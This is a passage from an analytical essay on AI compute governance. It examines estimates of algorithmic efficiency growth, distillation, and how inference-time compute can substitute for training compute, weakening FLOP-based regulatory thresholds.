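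The researchers expected two other changes to help only in large models. Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares some of the attention calculations to save memory. Both were harmful on the smaller model, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67 (1 is break-even), and came close to breaking even on the larger one, at 0.96 and 0.93. However, the published results for the larger model contradict each other. With either change, it reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.42 with sparse attention, against 3.54), which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the team's own formula. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that gains depend on scale. The 20- to 50-fold figure for the transformer comes from older papers, not from these runs.

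The team concludes that hardware controls would slow progress without stopping it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a member of the team, argues that a shortage of compute also makes the best methods harder to find, as Forethought later did. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who thinks that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson notes that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can run the largest ones. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips at the leading companies, enough to spot a promising method. If he is right, a limit on the largest training runs would do little to prevent discoveries unless it also covered medium-sized experiments.

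### Candidates to replace the transformer

The pressing question for planners is whether another architecture will overtake the transformer as the transformer overtook the LSTM. In a standard transformer, each token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models and linear attention instead keep a running summary of fixed size, and hybrids mix such layers with ordinary attention. Diffusion language models start with a masked or scrambled passage and refine all of it over several rounds. Looped or recursive models pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters.

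The experiments described above did not test any of these designs, so they provide no evidence that any of the designs lowers the compute needed at frontier scale. Mixture of experts has better support, but it modifies the transformer rather than replacing it. Gundlach and colleagues mention but did not test a more radical design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, whose inventors claim a steeper scaling curve.

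A claim that a new architecture or training method is more efficient needs matched runs at several sizes, with the old method tuned as much as the new one. It also needs a test by someone other than the inventors. Gundlach and colleagues found that the papers introducing a method generally reported much larger gains than later comparisons did. For rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues calculated a 70% gain from the original paper, while a later ablation gave 44% and another group found 10 to 30%.

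An architecture can also show little advantage in a small test and still be more efficient at larger scale. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer meet at around 10¹³ FLOP, so a researcher who compared them at that scale would have seen almost no difference. If a successor to the transformer behaved the same way, its full advantage would appear only in training runs that few companies can afford, and those companies could use it to train a dangerous model before anyone outside knew that the compute requirement had fallen.

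## Efficiency estimates from released models

Researchers can also estimate efficiency from models that other people have trained, including some trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than any in the controlled experiments. They collect each model's training compute, test scores and release date, and estimate how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen. Their estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold per year.

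### Two ways to find the rate

The simpler method is to pick a score and note each time a new model reaches it with less compute than any model before. Plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, these records should fall roughly along a line whose slope gives the yearly rate. But only a handful of models set a record at any one score, which can make the slope unreliable. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute fell at that rate for twelve months, it would shrink by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

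The other method fits one formula to many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a score that covered both old and new models, because most tests are too hard for the old ones or too easy for the new. They took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests and assumed that each result depended on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Estimating both together put every model on one scale, where GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then related a model's score S to its training compute C:

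S = m × ln C + b

Here m is the amount by which extra compute raises the score, and b stands for everything else that makes a model good. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of:

g = exp(Δb / m)

Ho and colleagues estimated m from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share their data and algorithms and differ mainly in size. The average m was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g was exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

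That figure depends heavily on m, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using only the second Llama generation gives a g of 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. When extra compute seems to help less, the formula attributes more of the improvement to efficiency, and the exponential magnifies the difference. Across the three generations, plausible values of g range from 1 to 50.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure productivity. The residual is the growth in output left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Similarly, b includes the effects of whatever researchers left out of the formula, including better data, help from a larger model and practice on the tests themselves. The formula also keeps m constant over time, so it can describe a curve that shifts but not one that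 gets steeper. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the data to test it.

### What the estimates hold fixed

The best-known estimate of efficiency growth, about 3-fold a year, comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, whose total gain the LSTM experiments tried to explain. It covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and measures the compute a model needs to reach a fixed loss, that is, to predict a standard text equally well. Training on carefully chosen text may improve this measure little. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), suggests that Meta's older Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Alibaba's much newer Qwen3, and that this doesn't matter to users. Newer models have learned what the benchmarks test, and an estimate that holds a benchmark score fixed includes that as progress.

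The 2024 study also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. Anson Ho, who led the study, now calls this assumption clearly false. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, he reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each major developer its own level of efficiency. Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.4-fold a year. The differences between developers were larger. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft 60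 times. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead estimates how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached, by any means, including learning from the earlier model. Scher had cited the 3-fold rate in his 2024 report with Thiergart. Using records from 2023 to 2025 at a series of score levels, he got 16-fold a year from the median level and about 60-fold from a weighted average. Some of the difference comes from models such as Grok 3 that used a lot of compute for their scores. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average falls to about 44-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold.

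| Estimate | Models | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Loss on a standard text | 3-fold (1.5 to 64, recalculated on later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, leaving out known distilled ones | A combined score from many tests | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | A test score, reached by any means | 16- to 60-fold |
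| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Score on one test, allowing for the developer | About 3.4-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | A judgement from earlier studies | Capability, counting post-training compute | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in what they measure. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest MMLU-Pro score, as the MIRI analysis does. This minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If those declines took a little over two years, they amount to roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The same data gave 3.4-fold a year for shared progress.

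A planner guarding against a fixed danger has more reason to care about the model that needs the least compute than about the average one, because a single low-compute method is enough to make a threshold obsolete. But the model with the lowest recorded compute is also the most likely to have an error in its compute estimate, or to have been tuned to the test. The 3 and the 60 are the two ends of the range that Barnett cites, so whether a threshold lasts two years or seven months depends partly on whether the planner is tracking the lowest-compute model or the average one.

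These averages don't show whether progress was steady or came in a jump. Ho and colleagues looked for a sudden change in the scores of leading models and found that the growth rate nearly doubled around April 2024. But the same procedure also detected a change 38% of the time in simulated data that contained none. A faster rise in scores could also come from more compute rather than better methods.

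### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, doubts in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that algorithms have improved nearly this fast. He accepts that the transformer was a large advance and that the Chinchilla correction mattered, but thinks other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than about 10-fold, or roughly 30% a year. He allows 2- or 3-fold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for a group of smaller changes, and perhaps another 2-fold for recent inventions that Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

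He attributes the rest of the apparent progress to other causes. Developers have paid experts to write training material, filtered out poor text and trained small models on the outputs of large ones. Engineers have also tuned their software to particular chips. They have to keep doing this as chips change, but the gains are limited because no one can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Methods for handling long texts matter too, though he couldn't quantify their effect. He leaves out training from human feedback and the training of reasoning models, which he thinks are important but hard to express as efficiency.

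Byrnes then questions two well-known rates. He regards the 3-fold figure of 2024 as mostly an effect of growing models, for the reason the LSTM experiments suggest. The other figure is from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. That would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible, and he suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, its use of each chip might drop from 60% of capacity to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who counts operations has already included it in the growth of compute.

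As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests seven years after GPT-2. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. He reaches the 600-fold reduction by multiplying gains of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from data. He chose those factors to fit, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

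One reader of Byrnes's post argued that training on feedback and on problems with checkable answers should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. The same reader said that synthetic data is itself the product of better algorithms, and that data for reasoning training would be useless if nobody had invented the training method. Byrnes replied that the two published rates did not refer to such gains, though he did not dismiss them. He is right about the 2024 study, since it measured loss.

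Another reader thought Byrnes had credited too much to hardware tuning and too little to algorithms. Large training runs used about 30% to 55% of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025, which leaves room for at most a 2-fold gain from tuning. The reader also listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the small-scale experiments had not covered, including an optimiser called Muon that may give a 2-fold gain by itself. After comments like these, Byrnes raised his estimate of core progress from 3- to 5-fold to 10-fold. He was less convinced by the reader's comparison of Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, with two 2023 models that needed about ten times as much compute for the same test score. Gopher's training text contained about twenty times as many books, so the difference in compute may well be due to data.

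A third complaint was that Amodei had offered 4-fold as the current rate, not as an average over seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but still thinks Amodei's description implies a total gain of at least 3,000-fold.

The best evidence on the dispute comes from a contest, running since 2024, to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on fixed data, as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the records amount to a gain of 1.6-fold a year if the starting design represents 2019, or about 30-fold over seven years. That is more than Byrnes allows, but contestants tuned their methods to this one target, and some of the tricks may fail in larger models. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer operations. Better use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1-fold, though the starting code was already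 well tuned.

Gundlach is also wary of crediting data with most of the progress. Adding changes in data raises his estimate to about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten times or more, so part of that gain comes from using data sensibly rather than from better text. He estimates that data quality alone accounts for a 2- to 4-fold gain over the whole period. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. Patel and Han's results fit that distinction, since they scored models on tests and found that data helped more than model recipes did.

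Byrnes is probably right that the core learning algorithm has improved more slowly than the headline rates suggest, though his figure of 10-fold since 2018 may be too low. But if better data lets a developer reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold fails just as it would if the algorithm had improved. His argument does affect forecasts, because a trend made up of one-off gains, costly data and the growth of large models may not continue at its past rate. Neither hardware tuning nor cheaper hardware affects a threshold measured in FLOP.

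### What a distilled model really cost

Distillation complicates all of these estimates. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. The compute requirement fell about 33-fold if researchers count only the student, but if they also count the teacher, the developer used 3% more compute than the original and got a slightly worse model.

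The student's compute is the amount needed to copy a capability when a stronger model is available. It is a poor guide to the amount needed to reach that capability for the first time. A company that can download a powerful open model, or buy the outputs of a closed one, may need only the smaller amount, while a government cut off from both would need something closer to the larger one. Researchers have no settled way to divide a teacher's compute among its students, and the training figures for most released models omit it.

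Distillation can also look like continuing progress even when the method has not improved. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that it should produce a single gain when developers first adopt it, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher allows a smaller student to reach the same score. The compute needed for a fixed score then falls each year because developers keep training larger or better teachers. If so, a halt to the largest training runs would also slow the fall in the compute small models need to reach that score.

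Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered the rate from about 6-fold to 5-fold, so distillation does not seem to account for their result. But they could not be sure which models to leave out. OpenAI may have trained its reasoning model o3 partly on the outputs of GPT-4.5, for example, and many recent models were trained on unknown amounts of synthetic text. Synthetic text may explain Microsoft's 60-fold advantage in the study by Mertens and colleagues, since its small Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written.

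### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models took about 100 times as much training compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP to pre-train GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025.

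Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. From around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training spending tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could match that model's performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

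OpenAI could in principle have applied those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, enough problems to train on, and the spare compute for experiments. OpenAI also faced pressure from rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could manage into a smaller model.

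GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4.5 but has a lower training compute figure. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its highest setting and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, so a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order. Part of GPT-5's advantage comes from reasoning at length when it answers, which training compute does not include. The figure also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and much of it went on experiments.

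Epoch AI did not expect the reversal to last, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Further growth would then cost as much as growth in pre-training had. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Missing compute figures

Checking that prediction would require a compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives the model's capability score, but compute is harder to find. Companies that keep their models closed often publish neither the number of parameters nor the amount of training text, so outsiders have to infer compute from other clues.

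Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 than about the training FLOP. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. Those figures imply between 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days, a 4.6-fold range that doesn't include uncertainty about how fully the chips were used. At a 3-fold yearly rate of progress, an error of that size equals about 17 months. Compute is also hard to estimate for older models. OpenAI never reported how many passes over the training text it used for GPT-2, and Gundlach found estimates of 12, 20 and 100.

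Most public figures for 2026 cover more than a single model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went into any one model. The data behind the MIRI estimate end in September 2025, and those of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, so neither study can show how efficient the closed models of 2026 are.

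These gaps can bias an estimated rate in either direction. Suppose the first model to reach some score is closed and used 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody outside the company knows that. The data then start with a less efficient open model that used 5 × 10²⁵. If a third model later needs only 5 × 10²⁴, the data show a tenfold fall when the true one was twofold. If the missing model is instead the last and most efficient of the three, the data understate the fall. Researchers also learn most about companies that publish their figures, and those companies often don't have the most capable models. The Rosetta Stone estimate of m, for instance, relies entirely on Meta.

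Missing figures also weaken the claim that scale explains most progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold in their data. The latest leading model in that data is GPT-4.5, whose compute is an estimate. Public data on post-training, the stage that let GPT-5 overtake a larger model, is even scarcer. Epoch AI found too little to work out any trend in how efficiently developers use post-training compute.

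More data of the kind now available would do little to settle how fast efficiency is growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found in October that existing estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. The paper modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. In its simulations, this never happened when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of the plausible range, but it happened 85% of the time in the fastest fifth. Narrowing that range would require the compute and test results of leading models at several sizes, which the companies that trained them already have.

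## Inference compute as a substitute for training compute

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency leave out most of what a user can gain by running a finished model for longer. The effect on a compute threshold depends on how much training this can replace. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP just by running longer, a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the smaller model.

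### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains the distinction between using extra compute sequentially and using it in parallel. A model working sequentially writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, or revises a draft, before it answers. A model working in parallel makes many separate attempts, and a person or program then picks the best one or takes the most common answer. Ten attempts, or a chain ten times as long, use roughly ten times as much compute.

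If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Someone also has to recognise the correct attempt, which is easy when the answer is a program with automatic tests or a proof that a computer can check, and hard when it is an essay or a plan.

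Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. The best way to use inference compute depended on the model and the problem, but the best achievable score rose with the compute budget.

Game programs relied on inference compute long before language models did. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second during play. Early language models gained much less from inference compute. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the models' individual attempts were too weak to make repetition worthwhile, and the models handled long texts poorly.

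From late 2024, reinforcement learning made longer chains of reasoning more useful. Developers give a model many problems with checkable answers and adjust its parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns to try an approach, detect an error and start again, and a longer chain gives it room to do so. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics contest rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more compute per question.

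### Ord's argument about thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concluded that users could raise a model's capability after release by using more inference compute, which would weaken any rule based on training compute. He also concluded that developers could use long-running models to produce training data for a better model of similar size.

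For the first argument, Ord used a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 10,000 times the usual inference compute is equivalent to increasing a model's training compute by 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, which Ord rounded to 10²⁷. He acknowledged that many methods reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help. But companies were raising the plateau quickly, and OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

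Such a large budget is practical only for a small number of tasks. Ord gives 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer as typical figures for a GPT-4-level model. Someone with a thousand hard questions could use ten million tokens on each, 10,000 times the usual amount, and still generate only a thousandth as many tokens as the developer trained on. A company answering billions of questions could not use that many tokens on each one. The option of using a large budget on a few tasks is a problem for a rule meant to prevent misuse, because a person seeking help with a weapon may need only a few good answers.

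Ord (2025) added that point about misuse in the October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* and also softened the main claim. Ord had written that inference scaling threatened to "break" governance by compute thresholds, but changed this to say that it complicates such governance. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training.

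### Exchange rates before reasoning models

The rule of thumb relies partly on an older paper, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). The paper examined five techniques, including repeated sampling and the search that game programs use, and estimated how much extra inference compute would make up for a given saving in training compute, relative to models such as GPT-4.

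| Type of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or skills | About 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

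The last row is the most alarming and the least certain. It comes from extending a curve, fitted to the results of DeepMind's programming-contest system AlphaCode, over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. Villalobos and Atkinson, who made the extrapolation, therefore had low confidence in the largest savings and expected few economically important tasks to allow them, though they named hacking as a possible exception.

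An experiment a year later compared the two uses of compute directly. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, took a Google language model and a version about 14 times larger, and gave the smaller one enough extra inference to equalise the total compute. Suppose both models train on X tokens, and the larger one, with M times as many parameters, generates Y tokens in use. The smaller model can then generate k times as many tokens, where:

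k = M + 3(X / Y)(M − 1)

When M is 14, k is about 400 if the larger model trains on ten times as many tokens as it generates, but only about 18 if it generates ten times as many as it trains on. The smaller model therefore has the biggest advantage when it answers few questions.

On high-school competition mathematics, the smaller model often did better than the larger one on easy and intermediate questions, and sometimes on hard ones when it had few questions to answer. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and training a larger model was the better use of compute. The result probably somewhat overstates the benefit of inference compute. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the small model to revise and check its work, and they did not count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question.

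### Published results for recent models

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's arguments on newer models during a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), he used published scores on four benchmarks: hard science questions (GPQA Diamond), a mathematics contest (AIME 2025), expert questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models grouped by release date and by estimated training compute.

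In every half-year period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests their scores generally peaked at a higher number of tokens. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla states that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, a factor of 25. However, his two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both 1.4 and 1.16 fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks.

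Both figures may overstate the inference compute needed, because they compare token counts and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. If that held here, 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute, and 25 times as many would take about 8 times as much.

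The flattening is weaker evidence than it looks. A test score can't exceed 100%, so any curve must flatten as models approach full marks. Each curve also joins results from different models, most run at settings their developers chose, so it doesn't show where a single model would stop improving. Ruiloba Portilla adds that the data don't capture sampling repeatedly and selecting the best answer, the method behind the largest savings in the 2023 estimates.

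A comparison of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids some of these problems. They were released on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same increase in tokens. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service tasks.

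The larger model's advantage generally grew with the difficulty of the test. This comparison suggests that inference replaces training least effectively on harder, longer tasks, where the small model gained least from extra tokens. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, but Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. The individual ratios are rough because each slope comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

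Small models have nonetheless matched much larger ones on some tests. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, among models that take both images and text, those with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained the most from extra inference and sometimes overtook larger models, but that extra inference made results worse on tests that required only perception. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting by using recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly merges batches of its own attempts. It also cites the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

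These cases show that extra inference can close a gap between particular models on particular tests. They don't show how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace, because OpenAI and Google have not published the training compute of their models in these comparisons. The cases still matter to planners who expect closed models to stay well ahead of models anyone can download.

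### Larger budgets and longer tasks

Most published benchmark scores come from short runs. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how much run length affects scores. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When the text grew too long, the model's own summary replaced the earlier part. The model could also submit up to 999 answers.

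Scores on hard mathematics, command-line tasks and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well past the usual inference budgets, while other tests showed smaller gains. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget could increasingly understate what the best models can do. A plateau in ordinary test results may therefore reflect the limited budget rather than the models' abilities.

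In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software repair tasks. Such feedback is easier to get for some dangerous tasks than for others. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, while someone designing a biological weapon would need a laboratory to find out.

Work that takes hours or days is harder to judge. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) on fourteen open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. It converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Among n + m independent attempts at a problem, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with odds of n to m.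 Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, which provides a baseline for comparison.

The agents kept improving, and several at first gained more than 400 points from each tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining less, so starting again would have been a better use of the tokens than continuing. The best human contestants on one shared programming problem kept improving for days and overtook the agents. On a packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones.

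This slowdown may not last. *Infrathon* (2026), a test in which agents speed up the software that runs AI models, compared one long run with two or four shorter runs of the same total length. The long run did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six tasks with OpenAI's Astra. The shorter runs did better in the other three, all with a Claude model.

Neither experiment compared models with known amounts of training compute. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) relates progress during a long task to a model's measured capability, but capability is not the same as training compute, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show. So although longer runs help on long agentic tasks, nobody has published an estimate of how much training compute they replace, like the one for GPQA Diamond.

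### Inference inside training

Ord's second argument concerns compute that a developer uses for inference before release, in a method called iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a clear success of this method. It began with a network that suggested moves for a given position and estimated the chance of winning. In the amplification step, a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which let it choose better moves than the network could suggest unaided. In the distillation step, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search program's choices and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

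After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for an earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. DeepMind had used compute-heavy inference during training to give the network ability that it kept when it ran with much less compute.

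A developer could try the same with a language model. A reasoning model would produce long solutions, and the developer would keep the good ones and train a new model to reach the same answers in fewer steps. If this worked repeatedly, capability could rise a long way without the model getting larger. Ord thinks the European rules count this inference as training compute, so an accurate total would rise with every cycle. The total would not include the inference if another company's model produced the data, as in ordinary distillation.

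Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes good data easy to identify. The same is largely true of mathematics and programming, but not of most other subjects. Ord warned that the process might stop improving after a few cycles or work only in some fields. In October 2025 he wrote that nobody had seen a company use it successfully for language models, and he took this as a reason for doubt.

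Ruiloba Portilla looked for indirect signs. Relative to the Chinchilla recipe, models have shrunk to about 0.58 times their size each year while training on more text, which makes them cheap to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year. That figure is unstable, since a weighted average gave 32,000-fold, which dropped to 27-fold when one unusual group of models was excluded. Cheap inference makes it easier to generate training data in bulk, and he concludes that the conditions for the cycle are in place.

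But companies would want small, cheap models anyway, because they pay for inference every time a customer asks a question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who expects to draw many samples per question should train a small model on much more text than Chinchilla advises. The trend towards smaller models is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone is running Ord's cycle.

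Public experiments with agents that train other models show limited returns so far. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), about 90% of an agent's improvement on school mathematics came in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, more tokens refined the agent's first strategy without leading it to a better one. These experiments test a related ability rather than the cycle itself, which would take place inside companies that publish little about their training.

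### Capability after training ends

The assumption that capability is mostly fixed when training ends is therefore only roughly true. On benchmarks with definite answers, training seems to set a range of capability, and the amount of inference compute determines where in that range the model performs. Good evidence supports a tenfold saving in training compute. In Ansari's hypothetical example, that would lower the requirement from 10²⁶ FLOP only to 10²⁵, which is the European threshold. The example's full drop to 10²⁴ would require the hundredfold saving that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for step-by-step reasoning. Ord's thousandfold example would require extra inference to keep improving performance over four orders of magnitude, which the published comparisons don't establish.

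The range may widen as developers keep finding ways to make longer runs productive, so officials may have to lower the threshold more than once. Better tools and better programs for coordinating an agent's work can also raise capability without retraining. Goemans and colleagues group these with inference as "non-model gains" and argue that developers cannot foresee all of them before release.

Larger inference budgets are also becoming easier to supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer's tests at release might allow a million tokens per task, and a year later a user could run the same model with a hundred million. The tests would then no longer describe what the model could do, even though its training compute had not changed.

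## The record of forecasts based on compute

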